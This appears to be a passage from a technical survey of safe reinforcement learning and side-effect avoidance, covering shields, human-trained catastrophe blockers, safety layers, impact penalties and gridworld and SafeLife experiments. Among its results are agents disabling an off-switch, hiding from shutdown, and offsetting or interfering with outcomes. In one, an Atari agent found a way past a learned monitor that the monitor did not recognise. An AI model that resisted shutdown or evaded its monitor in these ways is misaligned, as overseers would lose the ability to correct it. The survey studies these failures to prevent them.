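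Risk aversion can even make a robot break a vase that an ordinary robot would have spared. Suppose another route avoids the vase and takes four steps if a door is open, which happens 90% of the time, and ten steps if it is closed. The route is worth 0.857 with the door open and 0.630 with it closed, for an average of 0.835. An ordinary robot takes this route because the direct one, which breaks the vase, is worth 0.815. A robot that maximises its average over the worst tenth of outcomes values the longer route at only 0.630, so it takes the direct route and breaks the vase, because the only risk its objective includes is a late delivery.

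CVaR helps once a designer has named broken vases as a cost. A designer could also make the robot cautious about the reward by giving it several candidate reward functions and having it maximise the worst result among them. If one candidate penalises broken vases heavily enough, the robot takes the detour, but someone has to think of including that candidate. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) raise this difficulty in *Conservative Agency*, where they do not assume that designers can specify either all the relevant constraints or a reasonable set of possible rewards.

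### Checking actions before they happen

Risk measures also give little protection to an agent that hasn't yet learned what its actions do. García and Fernández argue that such an agent can't completely avoid bad outcomes in a dangerous environment without outside knowledge. Designers can supply some of this knowledge at the start. The winners of a 2009 helicopter-control competition, for example, began their search with neural networks that copied error-free teachers. Exploration can still take the agent into situations its initial knowledge doesn't cover, so researchers have also developed ways to check each action before it takes effect.

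A shield is a program that allows an agent only those actions that cannot lead to a violation of a formal safety requirement. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct and use one as follows:

1. The designer writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen.
2. The designer supplies a rough model of the environment. It has to cover everything that could happen but needs no probabilities.
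3. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation, and finds all the states from which the agent can always prevent one.
4. During learning, the shield blocks any action that could take the agent out of those states.

The main example in "Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and nothing may be flowing out. Within these limits, the agent can learn which water levels save the most energy.

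The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. An agent whose unsafe choices are always replaced may never learn to avoid them, so this kind of shield has to stay on after training. The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, more than the model allows, the tank might overflow even with the shield on.

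Human intervention needs no formal model. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn to play slowed-down Atari games. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it then took over with the game at full speed.

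In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defences. The agent learned both games without a catastrophe, whereas agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the method cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat part of the level and score more points. After 16 million frames, an agent with an early version of the Blocker found a way to do this that the Blocker didn't recognise, by going to the top right corner of the screen and waiting there to be caught.

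The method also takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate this time by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong this was $0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120$, or a little over four hours. An agent that already mostly avoided the forbidden zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and the same calculation gives 110 days. The overseer's job was easier in these tests because a last-moment correction could prevent every catastrophe.

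People still supervise robots this way. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to intervene and which correction to make, and a human can take over as a last resort.

Learned action correction replaces the human judgement with a measurement. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, consider physical systems with a quantity that must stay below a limit $C$, such as the temperature in a data centre. They first record what happens under random actions and train a small neural network $g(s)$ to predict how strongly each part of an action affects the quantity. If $c(s)$ is its current value, the predicted next value is $c(s) + g(s)^\top a$. Whenever the policy proposes an action $\mu(s)$, a safety layer finds the closest action whose predicted result is within the limit. If at most one limit matters at a time, the answer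 is

$$a^* = \mu(s) - \lambda \, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left( \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top \mu(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}, \; 0 \right)$$

Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees, the limit is 25, and each unit of reduced cooling adds half a degree. The policy would reduce cooling by 4 units, bringing the temperature to 26. The formula gives $\lambda = (24 + 2 - 25)/0.25 = 4$, so the corrected action is $4 - 4 \times 0.5 = 2$ units and the predicted temperature is 25.

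In four simulated tasks that involved steering a ball or a spaceship within boundaries, agents with the safety layer did not cross a boundary in any of the ten training runs per task. Penalising the agent for going near the boundaries didn't prevent violations at any of the six distances that Dalal and colleagues tried. The safety layer's result excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions that they used to train the predictor for each task, some of which could end at a boundary. They argue that a real plant would set a cautious limit for this stage and switch to a backup controller when the system reached it. The method also works only when a correction in the last step or few steps can avert the danger, so it suits a cooling system better than a robot whose mistake shows up an hour later.

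More recent methods are designed to explore without first acting at random. *ActSafe* (2024) describes an algorithm that keeps a conservative set of policies estimated to be safe and runs the ones predicted to yield the most information. Its safety guarantee depends on mathematical assumptions about the environment.

In all of these methods, someone has to say what counts as harm. A shield needs a formula and a safety layer needs a sensor, so neither protects a vase the designer forgot. A human overseer who sees the robot heading for the vase can stop it even if nobody had thought of vases. The Blocker can learn to do the same, but only from cases the overseer has seen.

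### Harm in training and harm from the final policy

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. They describe safe reinforcement learning as focused on avoiding irrecoverable mistakes during training, and object that a safe learner with a misspecified objective can still end up with an arbitrarily bad policy. They expect AUP to be compatible with safe reinforcement learning, but they focus on what the optimal policy does. Their experiments therefore tested an agent's final policy for side effects, after it had learned in small simulated worlds by exploring completely at random for 4,000 episodes and partly at random for another 2,000.

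Researchers on safe exploration count the damage an agent does while it learns. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the benchmark of that name, gives the example of a self-driving car that should learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them. An agent that trains only in a simulator does no real damage when it breaks a vase during training. But Ray and colleagues expected developers to start training more agents directly in the real world, because simulators can't fully reproduce things such as human behaviour.

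Turner and colleagues' description fits safe exploration, but it is too narrow for the field as a whole. Kushwaha and colleagues define the field's goal as satisfying constraints in both training and deployment. The objection is still correct when the vase appears in neither the reward nor the costs, because a robot could satisfy every constraint throughout training and still break the vase afterwards. This suggests that the disagreement about misspecification matters more than the one about timing.

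The distinction also assumes that training ends. An agent that keeps learning in deployment has no final policy, so every mistake it makes is both a training accident and a failure in use. Saunders and colleagues' results suggest that this is a practical problem. Even after their agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between about one in a billion and 0.3. The agent seemed to forget the penalty for those actions, try them again and relearn it. It attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode while still learning, 0.003 with learning turned off, and zero with learning off when it also always took its highest-ranked action.

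Turner and colleagues' account of the problem has a similar overlap. They describe a repeated game in which designers write a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct the reward after seeing what goes wrong. Each policy results from one round of optimisation and gives the designers information for the next. A designer who freezes a policy before deployment can treat harm in training and harm in use as separate problems. But if the robot keeps learning in someone's house, a penalty that makes the optimal policy go around the vase isn't enough, because the robot may not be following that policy on a given day.

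## Penalising impact that nobody listed in advance

Researchers who study impact penalties want to give the agent a general reason to leave things alone, rather than try to complete the designer's list of hazards. Such a reason would protect the vase even though nobody mentioned it.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) compare the designer's difficulty in listing every unwanted side effect to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action does not change. In both cases, the list would be endless.

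Turner and colleagues argue that designers need to be able to correct mistakes, so an agent should stay able to pursue the correct goal even before anyone has told it what that goal is. If a faulty reward sends a factory robot to the wrong place, the designers can fix the reward and have lost little. If it leads the robot to break an expensive machine, fixing the reward comes too late, because the robot can no longer do what the corrected reward specifies.

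Impact penalties rely on the fact that many goals depend on the same things. A broken machine makes every kind of product harder to make, and spilt paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. A robot that preserves its ability to pursue a wide range of arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one too. This seems the best argument for impact penalties, since the designer doesn't need to know the hazard. But it assumes that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, which is an empirical claim.

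### A baseline and a deviation measure

A definition of impact can't count every change. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that any action, and even inaction, goes on to alter the future in subtle and irreversible ways. Krakovna and colleagues split the problem of defining impact into two choices. The baseline is the state with which the designer compares the agent's current state, and the deviation measure is the formula for how far apart the two are. At each step the agent receives

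$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation measure and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The formula penalises intended effects and side effects alike, so breaking eggs for an omelette and breaking a vase may incur similar penalties. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the small gain from going through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

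*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes the baseline as what happens by default, which may be bad, so it isn't a standard of good behaviour. If a vase would have fallen over anyway, the agent did not cause the breakage, and the penalty should not depend on it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly distinguishes a baseline for measuring impact from a reference value for judging performance.

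### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when someone switched the agent on. This works if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. But once the person has eaten, no one can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline may take the dish off the belt. They call this behaviour interference.

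The inaction baseline avoids the problem. It is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen.

A second conveyor belt example shows what can go wrong with an inaction baseline. The belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for it at every step. The agent therefore does best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward and putting the vase back so that it breaks after all, which is called offsetting.

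Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on just the last step. The agent is penalised once for removing the vase, when it earns the reward. On the next step the rescued vase is already part of the baseline, so putting it back doesn't reduce the penalty.

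Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer compares a rollout from the state after the action with one from the state after doing nothing. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives a penalty for the difference. This requires a model that predicts the future well enough.

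The penalty also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so the baseline at every moment contains a wrecked car and the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. Following the road would be a better default, but specifying it means going back to writing rules for a particular task.

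### Measuring the deviation

The three main deviation measures all depend on what the agent could still do. The first two use reachability. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)} \right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_r$ below 1, states that are further away count as less reachable. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the undiscounted case, $R$ is simply the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to $y$.

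Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

Researchers on safe exploration had already used the ability to return to a starting state as a constraint. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead averages over all the states in the world, written $\mathcal{S}$, and counts how much less reachable each has become:

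$$d_{RR} = \frac{\sum_{s} \ell(s)}{|\mathcal{S}|}, \qquad \ell(s) = \max\left\{ 0, \; R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s) \right\}$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the loss of reachability for state $s$, and a gain counts as zero.

Suppose a robot can stand in any of five positions in a room with two vases, each whole or broken. The room has $5 \times 2 \times 2 = 20$ possible states. The robot can move freely between positions and break vases, but it can't mend them. In the baseline state both vases are whole, so the robot can reach all 20 states.

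If the robot breaks one vase, it loses the ten states in which that vase is whole. Without discounting, each lost state counts as 1, so the relative reachability penalty is $10/20 = 0.5$. If it breaks both vases, only the five states with two broken vases remain, and the penalty is $15/20 = 0.75$. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases, because the robot can't return to the baseline. Under that penalty, a robot that has to break one vase to do its task would have no reason to spare the other.

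Relative reachability only partly fixes this. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so in a room with many vases the total penalty is 0.5 after one is broken, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The tenth adds less than 0.001. All vases are equally valuable in this example, but the added penalty for breaking the first is about 500 times that for breaking the tenth.

The measure does protect the vase in the original box-carrying example. The robot gained about 0.08 by going through the vase, which broke on the third step. As before, breaking the only vase halves the number of reachable states, so with a stepwise baseline any $\beta$ above about 0.18 makes the detour better. If the robot could also carry the box back, delivering it would incur no penalty without discounting. The designer doesn't have to mention vases, but someone still has to choose $\beta$.

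Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the reachability of states with the agent's ability to earn a set of auxiliary rewards, $R_1, \dots, R_n$. These needn't have anything to do with the task. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most that the agent could expect to earn under $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, then

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

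The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose the agent could earn 10, 8 and 2 under three auxiliary rewards after doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 3 after breaking a vase. The changes add up to $0 + 5 + 1 = 6$ and the denominator is $10 + 8 + 2 = 20$, so the penalty is $0.3\lambda$. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward for each state, where only losses count.

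AUP penalises gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will switch it off unless it hides. Once off, it can earn nothing under any auxiliary reward, so hiding leaves it better able to pursue all of them than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding, but the absolute value in the formula penalises it heavily. The absolute value also penalises improvements, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can keep an agent from making desirable changes.

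### Tests in small gridworlds

Researchers ran the main tests of these ideas between 2018 and 2020. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination of baseline and deviation measure in the sushi world, the vase world and a box world. In the box world, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer path pushes it to the side. Neither path lets the agent return to the exact starting state, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of the box.

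The agents trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without exploration, and Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. They used a score that the agents never saw, scaled so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world. The main results with discounted measures were:

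| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Good | Good | Pushes box into corner |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Takes sushi | Good | Good |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Good | Puts vase back | Good |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Good | Good | Good |

The baseline caused interference and offsetting, while the deviation measure caused the failure with the box. The attainable utility measure gave similar results to relative reachability. Penalties can also do harm, since the agent without a penalty behaved well most of the time in the sushi and vase worlds.

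These tests favoured the penalties. The agents had a perfect simulator to calculate what would happen if they did nothing. For every penalty, Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one with the best hidden score, which a designer who doesn't know what the side effects are couldn't calculate.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. In each, the agent could earn 1 point for its task and lost 2 hidden points for one side effect. One world tested whether the agent would wedge a crate in a corner, and another whether it would bump into a person. Two more tested for offsetting and interference. The fifth had an off-switch, and unless the agent disabled it within two steps, the episode ended before the agent could reach its goal. The AUP agents used 30 auxiliary rewards that assigned a random number to each state. All the agents except the standard and model-free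 ones planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Offsetting | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP (stepwise, counts gains and losses) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
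| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction, losses only) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard agent, no penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The full version of AUP passed every test, but its advantage seems to come mostly from its stepwise baseline and its penalty on gains. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass too if it had both, so the result isn't strong evidence that auxiliary rewards are better than reachability.

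More surprisingly, five random rewards were enough in the crate world. If abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, a designer would need a huge number of random rewards before one happened to resemble "don't push the crate into the corner". The result supports the claim that these abilities rise and fall together, at least in a world of a few dozen states where one move can put a large share of them out of reach.

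Model-free AUP learned from experience without simulating the future, and its failure with the off-switch shows why rollouts matter. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996, as in the experiments. If the agent disables the switch on the first step, it can expect a total of $1/(1 - 0.996) = 250$. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so its best attainable total is 249. The difference is only 1, so the agent incurs almost no penalty for disabling the switch. Compared with a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing and is shut down, disabling the switch makes a difference of 250.

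Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ didn't help the model-free agent. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the value of every auxiliary reward to zero. With $\lambda$ above 1, the penalty for finishing was therefore larger than the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This reduces the chance of deploying an agent with too weak a penalty, and it doesn't require knowing what the side effects are.

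The two groups' results on shutdown mostly agree. In Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test with an inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, and agents penalised for any change did not. But all their agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent with that baseline disabled it. The outcome can depend on implementation details even in an environment this small.

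### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

By 2020 the penalties worked in gridworlds, but their formulas were somewhat ad hoc. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* derives a similar rule from the assumption that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do another task in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase.

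The method adds a reward instead of subtracting a penalty. Each possible future task $i$ is to reach some goal state, and the agent's extra reward in state $s_T$ is

$$r_{aux}(s_T) = \beta \, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i) \, V_i^*(s_T)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and the experiments used the same probability for every goal state. $V_i^*(s_T)$ is $\gamma^n$ if the agent needs $n$ steps to reach the goal, and zero if it can't reach it. $D(s_T)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that.

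On its own, this reward causes interference. Future tasks that involve the sushi are possible only if nobody eats it, so the agent takes it away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode. In a world without chance, if the real agent would need $n$ steps to complete a future task and the reference agent would need $n'$, the value of the task becomes

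$$V_i^*(s_T, s'_T) = \min\left( \gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'} \right)$$

The agent gets no credit for tasks that would have been impossible by default, and no extra credit for making a task easier than it would have been. In the sushi world, the reference agent lets the person eat, so tasks that involve the sushi are worth nothing, whatever the real agent does. Krakovna and colleagues show that, in deterministic worlds, this method gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

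They also define interference precisely. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when it receives only the extra reward and no task reward, some policy earns more than the baseline policy. It would then depart from the default for a reason unrelated to its task. They prove that the version with a reference agent never creates this incentive in a world without chance. Chance makes the definition harder to apply. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let this happen on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase itself on the others, so the comparison has to be with what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulator can replay an occasion with the same random events, but it is unclear how to do this anywhere else.

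The reference agent starts at the beginning of the episode. Krakovna and colleagues had earlier preferred stepwise baselines, but changed their minds because of cases like this one. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. A stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. With a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, the vase stays intact in the comparison, so the agent closes the door.

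Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both forms of offsetting, but the first is desirable and the second defeats the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest leaving this distinction to the task reward. If the agent earned a reward for every step on which the vase was whole, instead of a single reward for picking it up, it would have no reason to put it back. This seems sensible, because a designer can more easily describe what the task should achieve than everything it should leave alone. But the impact measure is then safe only when the designer has written the task reward in the right form.

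The experiments added two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent collects two or three coins and can push the same number of boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. Collecting a coin is itself irreversible. The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode, which means interference in the sushi world and side effects elsewhere:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
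|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the start failed whenever the task required an irreversible step. After that step, the agent had already lost the reward, so nothing discouraged it from pushing boxes against walls. The exact version of the future-task method prevented every side effect but ran out of memory with three coins. The neural network version could handle three coins, but its agent still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward.

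Krakovna and colleagues also set the weight $\beta$ more realistically than in the earlier study. They chose the highest value at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the neural network. A designer can do this without knowing what the side effects are.

### SafeLife

A method that works in three hand-built gridworlds may not work in others. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) provides a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. Under these rules, a small disturbance can become a large one many steps later.

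The agent moves around the grid and earns points by creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns are often in the way and break easily, but they don't affect the agent's reward. Some levels also have spawners, which create new yellow cells at random. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't pass by memorising one layout.

Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the green cells after the agent's run with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Because the game can be chaotic or random, they sample 1,000 later states from each case rather than comparing single states. They then calculate how much cell density would have to move, and how far, to turn one average pattern into the other. Designers may not use this score in training or tell the agent that green cells matter, because that would solve the test by listing the hazard.

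Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In static levels, it somewhat reduced both side effects and performance. In levels with spawners, new cells kept appearing and adding to the penalty. This gave the agent a reason to destroy the spawners, which is the same as the sushi problem, although nobody had designed these levels to show it.

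A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife. The levels have billions of states, so an agent could never learn to pursue a reward that assigned a random number to each one. They used a single auxiliary reward, which they obtained as follows:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded images of the grid.
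2. A neural network learned to compress each image into one number, and this number became the auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could get after each action.
4. It then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps, while the weight of the AUP penalty rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose the number for its meaning or told the agent about green cells. Turner and colleagues compared AUP with ordinary PPO and with the starting-state penalty on four tasks:

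| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Starting-state penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | Higher | 28% | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | About equal | About 75% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

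This is the best evidence that an impact penalty can work outside toy worlds. It doesn't show that AUP is always the better penalty, because the simple one led to fewer side effects in two of the three static tasks. There, as Turner and colleagues note, the number of changed cells closely matches the hidden score. AUP's advantages are that it only lightly penalises changes the agent can easily undo, such as moving a crate, and still works when the world changes by itself.

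The size of the effect is uncertain. In separate runs on the first task with the same settings, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, instead of 28%, and results varied between randomly generated sets of levels. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues also tested agents on the same eight levels the agents had trained on. Side effects tended to increase when they used more levels, up to a new one in every episode, but even in its worst setting AUP caused fewer than PPO.

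In the gridworlds, using more auxiliary rewards had led to fewer side effects. In SafeLife, one worked well but four or eight worked poorly, and Turner and colleagues could not say why. They suspect that destroying a pattern reduces the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, so any one goal is a good enough indicator of damage. The agent's behaviour was also sensitive to the penalty weight. It was more cautious with a final weight of 0.5 than with 0.1, and at still higher weights it stopped moving.

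### What researchers have tried since 2020

Later work has addressed the theory more than the scale of the tests. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) describe an agent that doesn't know the true objective but will learn it later. Suppose that at every step there is a probability $p$ that the designer reveals it. They prove that until then the agent should act as if its reward were

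$$R'(s) = (1-p) \, \mathbb{E}\left[ R(s) \right] + p \, \mathbb{E}\left[ V_R^*(s) \right]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$, where the averages run over the objectives that the designer might have. The first term is the agent's best guess at the reward now, and the second is how well it could do once it knew the objective. The more likely an early correction, the more the agent should keep its options open.

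This gives a reason for penalties roughly like AUP's, but no one has derived AUP itself from it. Turner and colleagues also ran a test in two of the old gridworlds, in which agents learned the true objective after ten steps. Across 1,000 random objectives, an AUP agent did better than one without a penalty on 78% in the crate world, but on only 49% in the world with the pacing person. They did not know why the second result was so much weaker, and they called the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

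The formula can also be read, dangerously, as encouraging an agent to increase its options. People cannot necessarily control an agent with many options, and Turner and colleagues warn that an agent which seeks more may prevent people from correcting it.

A different objection is that all these measures protect the agent's own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about both AUP and future tasks. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a remedy, which counts what happens to others. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, its last reward becomes

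$$\alpha_1 \, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V) \, V(s')$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, each $V$ is one possibility for how well others could do from that state, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The two weights determine how selfish the agent is. Another version covers agents that act at the same time. It gives an agent that no longer needs a tool a reason to return it to the shed so that others can use it.

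This rule makes an agent help others as well as avoid harming them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that counts only losses compared with the starting state, but note that an agent might still do damage and then just enough good to offset it. Their approach needs some idea of the goals of other people or machines, so it only partly meets the original aim of avoiding such knowledge.

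In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri doubt that relative reachability, AUP or future tasks could work outside simulations. All three need a learning period before they can estimate what the agent is able to do, and the agent may cause harm during that period. The definitions also assume that the agent sees the complete state of the world, and rollouts become unreliable as small prediction errors add up. Schimpf and Fluri add that an agent may need to have a large impact, for example to stop another agent from doing harm, and none of the three measures separates good large impacts from bad ones. They ran no experiments, but the 2020 results support their concern about harm during learning, since AUP reduced the trained agent's side effects but did nothing to prevent mistakes in training.

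*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that many problems remain unsolved in defining low impact, as well as in implementing it. More recent papers mostly reuse existing components. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines a stepwise inaction baseline with a penalty that averages only the negative changes across several value functions. The 2019 off-switch tests suggest that this kind of penalty would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown.

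A similar penalty has also appeared in safe reinforcement learning. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm from each outcome, with harm measured relative to a reference action that the designer can fix in advance or take from a baseline policy. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents and adjusts its weight during use, because the original method offers no principled way to choose a weight that meets a given safety target.

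## Learning which side effects matter

Some researchers agree that designers can't list every side effect in advance but doubt that a general penalty on impact would solve the problem. They want the agent to learn from people or data which side effects matter. It can then avoid them using constrained planning, or multi-objective planning, which keeps several rewards separate instead of adding them up.

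In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) object that relative reachability doesn't account for human preferences and may penalise welcome side effects along with harmful ones. The vase's owner could quickly say whether breaking it matters, but people can't answer that question about every object in a house. The methods in this section therefore differ mainly in what they ask people for and what the agent assumes until it has an answer.

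### Asking which features may change

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world as a list of features, such as the position of each box and whether each carpet is clean. The user has told the agent that it may change some features and must leave others alone, but has said nothing about the rest. The agent treats these unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

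With $x(s,a)$ for the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$, the agent solves

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s,a) = 0 \text{ wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed}$$

plus the usual conditions that make $x$ a possible policy. This is a constrained MDP with a limit of zero. Its solution may be very slow, or may not exist, so the agent has a reason to ask questions:

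1. It finds the best policy on the assumption that the user permits every unknown change, and notes which features this policy changes.
2. It locks some of those features, plans again and notes any new ones. It repeats this for different combinations until nothing new appears. Features that never appear are irrelevant, because the agent would leave them alone whatever the user said.
3. It chooses a question about at most $k$ of the relevant features.
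4. It unlocks the features that the user permits it to change, and makes its final plan.

The third step uses minimax regret. Let $c$ be the set of unknown features that the user would actually allow the agent to change, and $u(q,c)$ the value of the best safe policy after the answer to question $q$. The maximum regret of $q$ is the most that the agent could lose by not having asked some other question $q'$ of the same size:

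$$\mathrm{MR}(q) = \max_{q'} \max_{c} \left[ u(q', c) - u(q, c) \right]$$

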